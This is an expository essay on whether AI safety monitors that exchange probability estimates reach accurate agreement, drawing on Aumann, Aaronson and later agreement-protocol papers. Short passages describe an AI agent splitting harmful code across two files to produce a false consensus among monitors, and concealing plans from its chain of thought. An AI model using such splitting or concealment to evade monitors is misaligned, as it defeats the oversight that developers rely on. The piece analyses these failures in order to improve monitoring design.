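For N agents that send messages over a network, Aaronson's limit is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the diameter of the network, the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. One agent acts as a hub. Estimates pass outwards from the hub to every other agent, then back inwards, and the cycle repeats. Aaronson says that sending messages in random order would also work.

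The diameter, d, matters because a large disagreement across the network can consist of small gaps between neighbours. If two monitors at opposite ends of a chain differ by 10 points, each pair of neighbours may differ by only 1 or 2. Progress depends on the square of the gap between neighbours, so a gap one-tenth the size produces only one-hundredth of the progress. With ten monitors, d is 1 if every monitor can send its estimate directly to every other. In a one-way ring, d is 9, and the limit is 81 times as high.

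This limit covers each pair of monitors separately. For all of them to be within ε of one another at the same time with probability 1 − δ, Aaronson replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the limit by another 100 for ten monitors. The limit counts messages sent one at a time, and he expects it to be lower if all the monitors report at once.

### How slow can the conversation be?

Aaronson also built a case in which the standard protocol is nearly as slow as his limit allows. Each agent holds a list of random signs, +1 or −1, and the quantity they estimate is 1/2 plus a sum of small terms. The first term depends only on the first agent's first sign, and each later term depends on the product of one sign from each agent. Neither agent can evaluate a product until it knows both signs.

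Suppose each term is worth 10 percentage points and each agent has two signs. The first agent has + and −, and the second has − and +. The first agent can evaluate only the opening term, so it announces 60%, which reveals its first sign. The second agent multiplies that sign by its own first sign, gets −, and announces 50%. This reveals the second agent's first sign, so the first agent can evaluate another product, and it returns to 60%. Each new announcement differs from the last by 10 points until the second agent repeats 50% and the first agent agrees.

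With longer lists, this continues until the agents have revealed all their signs. The lists can't be too long, because the gaps keep their size only while the sum stays between 0 and 1. A random sum of terms of size ε typically stays in that range for about 1/ε² terms. Aaronson shortens the lists by a logarithmic factor to make it unlikely that the sum will leave the range, so the conversation takes on the order of 1/ε² messages divided by that factor.

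The two results have similar formulas but give very different numbers. For ε = 1 point and δ = 1/2, the list length in Aaronson's proof gives a conversation of about 26 messages, while his upper limit is 20,000. For ε = 10 points, the formula gives a list length of less than one sign, so it doesn't show that any messages are needed. A better construction might force longer conversations, but the paper doesn't show that two monitors ever need close to 1,000 messages to get within 10 points of each other in 90% of cases.

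Other protocols can be much faster in the same case. In Aaronson's attenuated protocol, each agent sends a single message containing the first few of its signs, with noise that increases from one sign to the next until the nearly accurate first sign has given way to pure noise in the last. For δ = 1/2, about 11 signs are enough for any ε, so two messages of about 11 bits replace the whole conversation.

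This works because the disagreement comes from stopping suddenly. When one agent has just revealed a sign in full and the other hasn't yet replied, only one of them can evaluate the latest product, so they disagree by the full size of that term. If the signs fade out over 11 steps, each step leaves a gap 1/11 as large, and these gaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel.

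The attenuated protocol is an odd model for monitors, since its agents agree quickly by leaving out most of their evidence. But it shows that announcing one's full estimate every time isn't always the fastest way to agree. The best lower limit Aaronson could prove for every protocol is only of order log(1/ε) bits from each agent. It comes from a case in which each agent knows one of two large numbers and they must estimate the average. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is just 2 bits from each. He left open whether any case requires much more communication than this limit from every protocol.

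### Rare harms

Aaronson's limit applies to any quantity between 0 and 1. When the agents estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, the same argument gives a smaller limit that depends on the event's base rate p. Aaronson doesn't state this version, but deriving it takes two more steps.

The speaker's estimates average p, so their mean square is at least p² at the start. And since no estimate is larger than 1, its square is never larger than the estimate itself, so the mean square can't rise above p. The total increase available is p − p², or p(1 − p), and the limit becomes

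p(1 − p)/(δε²).

This is a quarter of Aaronson's figure for an event with a base rate of 50%, and a much smaller fraction of it for rare events. If 1% of outputs are harmful and ε = δ = 0.1, the monitors need about 10 messages instead of 1,000.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the monitors are before they see any evidence, and this uncertainty limits how far the conversation can move their estimates. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show more generally that, under the measures they define, the movement in a Bayesian's beliefs equals the reduction in their uncertainty on average. They use this result to construct statistical tests of whether someone is updating as a Bayesian would.

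Ten messages may be practical, but a δ of 0.1 is a weak standard when harm is rare. It allows the monitors to disagree in 10% of cases, and only 1% of cases are harmful, so they could disagree about every harmful output and still meet it. They come close to meeting it before exchanging any messages. Each monitor's estimates average 1%, so they can exceed 10% in at most a tenth of cases. The two monitors can therefore differ by more than 10 points in at most a fifth of cases.

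A developer who cares about the harmful cases should therefore choose δ in proportion to the base rate. With δ = 0.001, the monitors can disagree in at most a tenth of the harmful cases, and the limit rises to 990 messages. The table uses ε = 0.1 throughout.

| Base rate of harm | Limit with δ = 10% | Limit with δ at a tenth of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 |
| 1% | 10 | 990 |
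| 0.1% | 1 | 999 |

A low base rate is no longer an advantage once δ is tied to it. Weak evidence does shorten the conversation, because the mean square can't rise above the value it would have if the monitors shared everything. For the reasoning monitor and the log monitor, that ceiling is 0.0540, whereas the base rate of 18% alone would have allowed the mean square to reach 0.18.

Two estimates of a rare event's probability can also be close in percentage points but differ by a large factor. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two experts who estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². Their estimates are within 1 percentage point, but one is a hundred million times the other. The paper shows that modified versions of Aaronson's protocol also work for other measures of disagreement, including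 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is far larger between 0.01% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. The amount of communication still doesn't depend on how much evidence the experts have. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* finds similar rates for agents that are merely calibrated, and for agents that exchange recommended actions.

### When one exchange is enough

Each monitor needs to send only one message if their evidence is independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the output is harmful, learning what one monitor saw doesn't help us predict what the other saw. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong, 2022) proves that under this condition, whenever Bayesian agents with a common prior have similar beliefs, those beliefs reflect all of their information.

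The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the output is harmful than if it is harmless. When two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the ratios simply multiply. In logarithms they add:

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(first report) + log-odds(second report) − log-odds(prior).

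The prior is subtracted once because both reports already include it.

Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. One monitor reports 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so its evidence multiplied the odds by 24.75. The other reports 30%, or 3 to 7, so its evidence multiplied them by about 42.4. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the odds to about 10.6 to 1, a probability of 91%. Averaging the two reports would give 25%, which is lower than the second monitor's own estimate, even though the first monitor also found strong evidence of harm.

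The same two reports can imply very different combined probabilities under different priors. If half of all outputs were harmful, both monitors would have found evidence of safety, and the combined probability would be 10%. With a prior of 25%, it would be 24%, so averaging happens to work there. A system that combines monitors' scores without a base rate cannot distinguish these cases.

In this case the listener needs only the likelihood ratio of the speaker's evidence, not the speaker's partition, because any evidence that moves the speaker from 1% to 20% has the same ratio. If the monitors take turns, the first announces 20%, the second replies with 91%, and the first adopts it.

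The reasoning monitor and the log monitor in the earlier example don't meet the condition. With their prior of 18%, the formula would combine 20% and 30% into 33%, but the correct answer is 60%. An unplanned contact is more suspicious than the missing plan and the contact would suggest separately.

Overlapping evidence usually causes the opposite error. In another example from *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability of a heads-biased coin at 90%. If they knew they had seen different flips, the formula would apply and they should move to 99%, and if they knew they had seen the same flip, they should stay at 90%. Since they don't know which,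 they should move to about 94% after one exchange. Two monitors that read some of the same text, or that run on the same underlying model, probably fall between these extremes, and adding their log-odds would make them overconfident.

### Agreement that does not last

Aaronson's theorem limits how long it takes for the agents to first agree, but doesn't guarantee that they will still agree after the next message. Aaronson points out that, for any number of steps, two agents may nearly agree until that step and then disagree violently. He considers it unfair to count this late disagreement against them.

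His argument does limit how often this can happen. The mean square never falls, and it rises by more than δε² after every message that leaves the agents outside (ε, δ)-agreement, whether or not they had agreed before. So fewer than p(1 − p)/(δε²) such messages can occur in the whole conversation, though they may be scattered through a very long one.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agents agree almost at once but take a very long time to reach lasting agreement. The paper calls agreement lasting when running the protocol for longer could never change what the agents report.

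Two agents each receive a whole number from 1 to k. The numbers are always either equal or one apart, and the agents have to decide which. Each equal pair is, say, 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. An agent with a number in the middle, such as 40, knows that the other has 39, 40 or 41. The weights are 1, 1.5 and 1, so the probability that the numbers are equal is 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and the agent reports "different". An agent with the number 1 knows that the other has 1 or 2, so the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, and it reports "equal". The same is true for an agent with the number k.

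Suppose k is 100 and both agents have 40. In the first round, both say "different", so they agree on a wrong answer. They learn only that neither number is 1 or 100. The ends of the range are now 2 and 99, so an agent with 2 would say "equal" in the second round. Both agents say "different" again, which removes one more number from each end. They give the same wrong answer for the first 39 rounds. In round 40, their number is at one end of the range, and both switch to "equal".

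The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to k. With 100 possible numbers, either agent could have stated its number in 7 bits. For any k, the agents could have used just 2 bits in total by each saying whether its number was odd or even, because two numbers that are at most one apart are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even.

Bedaywi and colleagues have their agents report the better action, but reporting probabilities wouldn't help in this example. Every number inside the range gives 43% and every number at the ends gives 60%, so reporting the probability gives the other agent the same information as reporting the action. Both agents would announce 43% for 39 rounds, then announce 60%, and then be certain that their numbers are equal.

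## Is the probability they agree on the right one?

Two monitors can agree from their first messages even though their estimate is no more accurate than if neither had read anything. The right standard for their estimate is the pooled posterior, the probability they would reach if they shared all their evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis pointed out in 1982 that exchanging estimates doesn't always produce the pooled posterior.

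Suppose an AI agent has written two files. One contains a payload encoded with key A or key B, and the other contains a decoder for key A or key B. The program runs harmful code if the keys match and outputs gibberish if they don't. All four combinations are equally likely. Monitor 1 reads only the payload and monitor 2 reads only the decoder.

| | Decoder for key A | Decoder for key B |
|---|---|---|
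| **Payload in key A** | 25%, harmful | 25%, harmless |
| **Payload in key B** | 25%, harmless | 25%, harmful |

Whichever key monitor 1 finds, half the weight in its row is on harmful cases, so it announces 50%. Monitor 2 learns nothing from this and also announces 50%. They can repeat these figures forever. Their estimates are equal and common knowledge, as in Aumann's theorem, but the pooled posterior is either 0% or 100%. Either monitor could have settled the question by naming its key, which takes one bit.

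Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, who describe the same situation with two coins, call it a false consensus.

### How rare is a false consensus?

The 1982 paper also showed that such cases are rare, because the first announcement reveals the speaker's evidence under almost every prior. The exceptions are priors under which two cells give exactly the same posterior. These priors must satisfy an equation, and they take up no volume among all possible priors, just as a line takes up no area on a page.

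A tiny change to the two-file prior is enough. Suppose a payload in key A comes with the matching decoder 25.1% of the time and with the wrong one 24.9% of the time, while the bottom row stays the same. Monitor 1 now announces 50.2% if it finds key A and 50% if it finds key B. Monitor 2 can infer the key from this first message, so it replies with 0% or 100%.

If the monitors round to whole percentages, both figures become 50% and the false consensus returns. Rounding can cause a false consensus even when the rounded reports still carry some information, as with the slightly biased dice from earlier. Someone who rolled the least likely face rounds the chance of a match to 16%, while someone who rolled any of the other five rounds it to 17%.

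In about 70% of cases, neither person rolled the least likely face. The first says 17%, from which the second can rule out only that face. Five faces remain, so the second announces a probability of about 20% for a match. The first moves to 20% as well, and the exchange ends. Their estimates have changed and now agree, but the pooled posterior is still 0% or 100%.

The problem is worse when the evidence is long. A log of 1,000 bits can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents, but an estimate given as a whole percentage can take only 101 values. A single estimate would need at least 301 decimal digits to reveal which log the monitor has read, and no real monitor's estimates are that precise. The speaker would in effect be sending the whole log, encoded as a probability, and the listener would need to know the prior precisely enough to decode it.

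Treating the prior as a random draw is also hard to justify when the monitored system may be trying to avoid detection. An AI agent that wanted to hide harmful code would benefit from splitting it between two files so that each looked equally suspicious whether or not the other completed it. This would produce the exact or near ties that are treated as coincidences in the 1982 result.

### When extra evidence has diminishing returns

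Agreement does imply accuracy under some conditions, and the best-known one concerns how each monitor's evidence affects the value of the other's. We can measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it lowers the mean squared error of the estimate. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that in a case equivalent to the two files, each piece is worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 1/4.

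| Evidence | Value of monitor 1's evidence alone | Value to someone who has monitor 2's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors read the same file | Any amount | 0 |
| Two sensors, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors and a 50% prior | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Payload and decoder | 0 | 0.250 |
| Reasoning and tool log, from the earlier example | 0.0004 | 0.0120 |

The first two rows show substitutes and the last two show complements. A missing plan in the agent's reasoning is not very useful alone, but it is 30 times as useful to someone who knows whether the log contains a contact.

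Frongillo and colleagues use a stricter version called rectangle substitutes. The evidence can be laid out as a table, with one monitor's possible findings as rows and the other's as columns. Returns must diminish in the whole table and in every smaller table made by deleting rows and columns. The stricter version is needed because each message can rule out some findings, which deletes their rows or columns, and evidence that starts out as substitutes could then become complements partway through a conversation.

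Their theorem measures agreement and accuracy by mean squares. If the mean squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then the mean squared distance from either estimate to the pooled posterior is at most 10ε^(1/3). This holds whichever protocol brought the monitors into agreement.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the monitors nearly agree, monitor 2 can usually tell which interval monitor 1's estimate is in, so learning the interval would hardly change its own estimate.
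2. Now consider an observer who knows only the interval. Learning the rest of monitor 1's evidence would move this observer's estimate by no more than the length of the interval, which is small.
3. Monitor 2 has its own evidence as well as the interval. Under rectangle substitutes, the rest of monitor 1's evidence is worth no more to monitor 2 than to the observer.
4. Monitor 2 therefore has little left to learn from monitor 1, and its estimate is already close to the pooled posterior.

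The two files break step 3. The payload's key is worth nothing to an observer, but it tells monitor 2 everything.

The bound is very loose. If the monitors' estimates typically differ by 1 percentage point, it allows a mean squared error of 0.29, which is more than the 0.25 maximum for monitors that ignore their evidence and always announce the base rate. The monitors would have to agree to within about 0.006 points to guarantee a typical error of 10 points. The theorem shows that error must approach zero as disagreement does, but a developer couldn't use these constants to certify a particular estimate.

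The rectangle substitutes condition also rules out the pattern described earlier, in which agents nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply, because monitors that are close to the pooled posterior stay close to it, and therefore to each other. If the condition holds only approximately, with returns failing to diminish by at most δ on average, the error bound rises by only δ.

When monitors' evidence is substitutable, the estimate they agree on is guaranteed to be accurate, but it can also be accurate when their evidence is not. The reasoning monitor and the log monitor have complementary evidence and still reached the pooled posterior of 60%, because their possible estimates were far enough apart to reveal what they had found.

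Kong gets a better rate from a stronger assumption, that the monitors' evidence is independent given the truth. If each of n monitors has at most ε bits of information left to reveal about the outcome, then all their unshared evidence together holds at most nε bits. For example, three monitors with 0.01 bits each have at most 0.03 bits between them. The bound fails for the two files, which don't meet the assumption, because each monitor has 0 bits left to reveal but together they have 1 bit. The theorem holds even if the monitors announce only summaries of their beliefs, so under this assumption the total loss from rounding is at most the sum of the monitors' individual losses.

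### A weaker condition with a weaker guarantee

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a weaker standard. They compare the agreed estimates with the best rule from a chosen family, such as all linear scores, which multiply each feature of the evidence by a weight and add the results. Under their weak-learning condition, whenever a rule using both monitors' evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one monitor's evidence must also beat it, however slightly. This must hold for every probability distribution over the evidence and the outcome.

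Linear scores with bounded weights always meet the condition. So two Bayesian agents that talk for long enough will be at least as accurate as the best such score on their combined evidence, whatever their common prior. Progress may be slow, because the bound on the excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of messages. Halving the bound therefore takes 64 times as many messages.

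This covers some cases that substitutes don't. Suppose every output makes 0, 1 or 2 routine server contacts, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and harmful outputs make one extra contact. Half of all outputs are harmful. Monitor 1 knows the number of routine contacts and monitor 2 knows the total. The routine number alone gives no evidence about harm, so monitor 1 always starts at 50%. Monitor 2 announces 0%, 62.5%, 60% or 100% for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

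No formula that combines their two initial estimates can be fully accurate here, because the estimates can be 50% and 62.5% both for a harmful output with no routine contacts and for a harmless output with one routine contact. But if monitor 1 hears 62.5%, it can infer that the total is 1 and subtract the number of routine contacts to determine whether the output is harmful. Collina and colleagues use a similar subtraction to prove that interaction is sometimes necessary even when the best predictors are all linear.

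The strength of the guarantee depends on the family of rules. For the payload and the decoder, the best linear rule always gives 50%, so the monitors' false consensus meets the guarantee. If the family included the rule "harmful when the keys match", the weak-learning condition would fail, because neither monitor has a rule of its own that beats 50%. Collina and colleagues also prove that their approach needs this condition. For any families that violate it, there is a case in which the predictions pass every test on each party's own evidence but are worse than the best combined rule.

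### How bad can the agreed answer be?

A false consensus on a yes-or-no question is no worse than always giving the more common answer. With more possible answers, the loss can be much larger. Bedaywi and colleagues give an example in which two agents each hold a random digit and must name the last digit of the sum. The reward is slightly higher when the answer is 0. To each agent, all ten answers are equally likely, so both immediately propose 0 and never change their answer. They are right one time in ten, although they could have been right every time by sharing both digits, which takes about 8 bits. With three agents and two such sums, they are right one time in a hundred.

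In general, if a problem can be solved with c bits of well-chosen communication, agents in lasting agreement are guaranteed at least a fraction 2^(−c/2) of the achievable reward, and in the worst cases they get no more than this. The fraction is a half for 2 bits and about 3% for 10 bits. Monitors that had to identify which of many files to quarantine could therefore lose a larger share of the reward than monitors that only had to decide whether something was wrong.

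The same paper finds that the weak-learning condition implies that a short protocol exists, with a length that doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. Rectangle substitutes imply this too. So when either condition guarantees that agreement is accurate, the agents could also have solved the problem with a few well-chosen bits, though those bits may be hard to find.

### Which condition fits monitoring?

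If monitors read mostly the same text, their evidence is probably close to being substitutes, since a second reading of a transcript adds less than the first. The probability they agree on should then be close to the pooled posterior, though partly because each monitor has little evidence that the others lack. The overlap also means that the simple log-odds formula doesn't apply. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that overlapping training data causes the same problem when language models' posteriors are combined.

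Harm that an agent spreads over several files or steps is more like the payload and the decoder. This kind of evidence is more likely when a developer gives each monitor a different part of a long task to save compute or avoid duplicated work.

Many real cases will be mixed. Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes two signals, each with a shared part that is fully informative on one question and a private part that is useless for a second question until combined with the other signal's private part. Whether the signals count as substitutes overall depends on which question matters more. Two monitors would be in this position if both read the same project description and each also read a different one of the two files. They could correctly agree about the description and still miss the match between the keys, so a test that measures only the total value of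 each monitor's evidence could wrongly clear them.

A developer can easily choose complements by mistake, because they can look like two separate checks. The payload's key and the decoder's key, for example, are statistically independent, but once we know that the output is harmful, we can work out either key from the other. Kong's condition requires the opposite. The monitors' findings must be related overall but unrelated among the harmful outputs and among the harmless ones. A developer with labelled examples could check for this, at least roughly.

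The value of a source also depends on the decision that follows the estimate. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that one source can lower the value of another only if it can move the decision-maker's belief across a boundary where the best action changes. If it can't, it raises the other source's value or leaves it the same, however correlated the two are.

When harm is rare, a single monitor may often be unable to cross that boundary. In the earlier case, the base rate is 1%, one monitor reports 20%, the other reports 30%, and their independent evidence combines to 91%. If 20% and 30% are the highest estimates the monitors can reach alone, and the developer blocks outputs with an estimate above 50%, neither monitor would ever block anything, so each is worthless by itself for this decision. Together they would correctly block this output. Their evidence is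 therefore complementary for the decision to block, even though it counts as substitutes by Kong's definition.

The monitors reach 91% in one round if they exchange probabilities. But if each monitor sends only a flag, raised when its probability is above 50%, neither raises its flag, whatever the monitors have read. Neither learns anything from the other, so they agree forever not to block an output that their combined evidence shows is probably harmful.

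### Exchanging estimates or sharing the evidence

For ideal Bayesians, sharing the evidence is always at least as accurate on average as exchanging estimates. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a formula for the difference when each agent reports one perfectly accurate probability:

reporting loss = H(outcome | reports) − H(outcome | all evidence).

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. With the payload and the decoder, the loss is 1 bit, all of the original uncertainty. With the biased dice, exchanging exact estimates loses nothing, but exchanging whole percentages loses about 0.50 of the original 0.65 bits.

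Chu and Shen tested this on language models. In one task, three agents each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and independent of the others given the truth. A version of the earlier log-odds formula recovered the exact pooled posterior in all 32 cases for two Qwen models. In another task, one agent knew a customer's requirements, the other knew a product's specifications, and they had to decide whether the product was compatible with the requirements. Combining their probabilities gave the correct answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave the correct answer in all 60.

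Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the 44, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. Both Qwen models reported the exact probabilities, so the errors came from the format of the messages. The experiment combined only one report from each agent, but more rounds couldn't have solved the main difficulty. The product had to have the right one of two connectors, and an agent's estimate is the same whichever connector it knows about, so no sequence of estimates would reveal whether the connectors match.

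In a third task, Chu and Shen varied how much of the evidence was useful only in combination. For the larger Qwen model, the extra error from combining probabilities was within about 0.03 bits of the formula's prediction across nine settings. The smaller model's results were further from the prediction because it made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

Sharing evidence also spares the listener from working backwards from a number to what the speaker must have seen. The main argument against it is that a full log may be too long to send or read, whereas Aaronson's limit on the number of messages doesn't grow with the evidence. But when the evidence is short, sending estimates may not save space. In the sensor task, the three readings took 24 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the probability reports took 33.6.

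A monitor can also ask for the part it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with an entry for every code. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, the agents got 74 answers out of 100 right when the second sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 right when the first sent its code and got back the matching entry. Similarly, a monitor that found a payload in key A could ask which key the decoder uses.

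A model can receive all the evidence and still use it incorrectly. When Chu and Shen compressed a manual of 1,024 entries to fit into a single message, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when they let it reason for up to eight times as long. Asking for the right entry also produced 25 correct answers and needed only 28 tokens of messages, but it used about eight times as much total computation as the first attempt with the full manual.

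## Can AI monitors be said to share a prior?

If two monitors read the same text and start from the same prior, Bayes' rule gives them the same posterior, so they agree before exchanging any messages. Language models don't always behave this way, even when both monitors are the same model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI judges check outputs against written criteria. When they ran one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, twice on the same 82 questions, the two runs gave the same verdict on only 71.

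A comment on the LessWrong post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* gives three reasons why people who try to be rational may still disagree. They may not have shared all their information, they may have different priors, or they may use different shortcuts and make different errors in their calculations. For AI monitors, these correspond roughly to differences in context, training and computation.

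### What counts as private evidence?

Anything that one monitor has read and the other hasn't can count as private evidence, as long as the other knows what it might have contained. This covers logs, files, search results and reports from other monitors.

If one monitor's prompt defines "harmful" as any breach of policy and the other's defines it as serious damage, the monitors are estimating the probabilities of different events, which need not be equal. Aaronson points out that ambiguity alone isn't an obstacle, because monitors with a common prior would agree on the probability of each reading of an ambiguous sentence. This argument doesn't apply if either monitor simply adopts one reading instead of treating the wording as uncertain.

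Differences in computation mostly can't count as private evidence. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a random draw that has nothing to do with the output carries no information about it. If two runs of the same monitor report 20% and 30% for this reason alone, neither has evidence about the output that the other lacks. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, consider a similar situation, in which people's estimates depend on their "mental context", such as their recent thoughts and chosen assumptions. They recommend that someone who doesn't know which context is most reliable average over many of them. Averaging is sensible for two runs of one model on one text, though it was the wrong response for the reasoning monitor and the log monitor, which had different evidence.

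Sometimes one run does find something, such as that an encoded string is a command to delete files. The text already implied this, so an ideal Bayesian agent would have known it. We can still treat the finding as evidence if we add logically impossible states in which the string decodes to something else. Cowen and Hanson mention this way of modeling Bayesian agents that don't know every logical truth. The monitors then need a common prior over the results of calculations they haven't done yet.

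*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) studies agents that want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. Under certain consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also knowingly disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. An average error is the same in every state, so private evidence about the state can't explain a disagreement about it. If two AI monitors of this kind knowingly disagreed, they would in effect be disagreeing about how accurately they reason.

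Training is the hardest to classify, because it can give a monitor evidence, a different prior, or both.

### Two priors and one piece of evidence

Suppose monitor 1 starts with a 1% probability that an output is harmful and monitor 2 starts with 20%. Both read the same log, and both judge its contents to be ten times as likely if the output is harmful as if it is harmless. Monitor 1's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. Monitor 2's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. Although they agree on how strong the evidence is, the gap between their probabilities has grown from 19 percentage points to 62.

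| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Monitor 1 (prior 1%) | Monitor 2 (prior 20%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 10 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| 100 | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% | 9 |

Monitor 2's odds are always 24.75 times monitor 1's, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. Strong enough evidence brings the probabilities close together, but exchanging estimates doesn't. If each monitor knows the other's prior, monitor 1 learns from monitor 2's estimate of 71% only that the likelihood ratio was 10, which it already knew. The monitors can repeat 9% and 71% indefinitely, and neither makes an error given its own prior.

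The exchange can do harm if the monitors wrongly assume that they share a prior and have read different things. Monitor 1 would then treat Monitor 2's 71% as very strong new evidence, combine it with its own evidence using the log-odds formula, and move from 9% to 96%. Monitor 2 would treat Monitor 1's 9% as evidence of safety and fall to 50%. They would still be 46 points apart, with Monitor 1 now holding the higher estimate.

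### When more evidence doesn't bring agreement

Monitors with different priors may not converge, however much evidence they share, if they are unsure how to interpret it. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models two people with different priors who see the same infinite sequence of signals, each pointing to one of two possible states. If both are certain that the signals are right more often than wrong, they will learn the truth and agree, even if they differ on how reliable the signals are. If they consider every level of reliability possible, including that the signals usually mislead, they never agree.

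Suppose a scanner runs a very large number of tests on one output, and 70% of them raise an alert. Either the output is harmful and the tests are right 70% of the time, or it is harmless and they are right 30% of the time. If both monitors consider 70% accuracy four times as plausible as 30%, the alerts multiply each monitor's odds that the output is harmful by four. Monitor 1's probability of harm rises from 1% to about 4%, and monitor 2's rises from 20% to 50%. More tests won't change these estimates, because they will only confirm that 70% of tests raise an alert.

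In this example, the shared evidence more than doubles the gap between the monitors' estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, disagreement must grow for some pairs of priors. The two people in their model also know in advance, with probability 1, that they will never agree.

A little doubt about the signals can cause more than a little disagreement, depending on how the doubt is distributed. As the doubt becomes very small, agreement returns if the probability of surprising reliability levels falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. If that probability falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, the disagreement can remain.

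One reason for such doubt, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, is that someone may be trying to manipulate the observers' beliefs. This is especially relevant to monitoring because a harmless-looking chain of thought may mean either that an agent has no harmful plan or that it has learned to leave such plans out. Two monitors that assign different prior probabilities to concealment could read thousands of these transcripts and still disagree.

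### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Having the same prior isn't quite enough for the theorem. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that Aumann's proof requires the agents to know in common:

- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates on it by conditioning;
- that whatever an agent knows, it knows that it knows;
- that each of them updates only on true propositions.

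If we weaken any of these, two agents can have the same prior, have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, and still disagree.

We can see how by adapting the earlier case of the two files, in which harm occurs when the payload and the decoder use the same key. Suppose the prior is now:

| | Decoder for key A | Decoder for key B |
|---|---|---|
| **Payload in key A** | 12.5%, harmful | 12.5%, harmless |
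| **Payload in key B** | 37.5%, harmless | 37.5%, harmful |

Monitor 1 reads the payload and reports 50% whichever key it finds. Monitor 2 reads the decoder. If it finds key A, it reports 25%, because the harmful case has a quarter of the weight in that column. With the same prior, it would report 75% for key B. But suppose the developer sends all key B decoders to an older version of monitor 2, which has a different prior and also reports 25% for them.

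The true keys are both A. The two monitors that are running have the same prior, and both have updated it correctly. Yet one reports 50% and the other 25%. Each would have reported the same figure whatever it had found, so both figures are common knowledge and neither monitor learns anything from the exchange. They continue to disagree because Monitor 1 can't tell whether the report comes from the current version or the old one, which isn't running, so it doesn't know that they share a prior.

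Two copies of one model given the same instructions are the best candidates for monitors with a common prior. Lederman's result suggests they should also know that they are copies. A developer could state this in a prompt that both receive, though each monitor would also have to rely on the other to update as expected.

### Does a difference in priors need a justification?

Aaronson presents an argument from Cowen and Hanson that rational agents shouldn't have different priors. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Before that influence, they had the same prior. So what we called their priors are really posteriors, reached from one prior through different experiences. If we keep going back, the difference could be in their DNA, but even then it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion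 they would not have held with different genes.

This argument is easier to apply to AI models than to people, because developers can record how they train a model. Suppose that before training, both monitors assigned equal probability to every base rate of harm from 0% to 100%. Monitor 1 then trained on 98 outputs, none of them harmful, and monitor 2 trained on 8 outputs, one of which was harmful. By the rule for Aumann's coin with an unknown bias, their estimates of the probability that the next output is harmful would be 1/100 and 2/10, or 1% and 20%.

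These are the "priors" from the earlier example, but now they are posteriors based on private evidence. The two training sets together contain 106 outputs, one of them harmful, which gives a probability of 2/108, or about 1.9%. With the log's likelihood ratio of 10, both monitors should report about 16% instead of 9% and 71%. To reach 16% by exchanging estimates, they would need to know enough about each other's possible training sets to infer the evidence behind "1%" and "20%". That is a demanding requirement for real models, which are trained on trillions of words.

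Training also creates differences between monitors that don't reflect evidence. Developers set a model's initial weights at random and shuffle the order of its training data. A developer may also penalise missed harms more heavily than false alarms, which can raise the probabilities a monitor reports even though the penalty carries no information about how common harm is.

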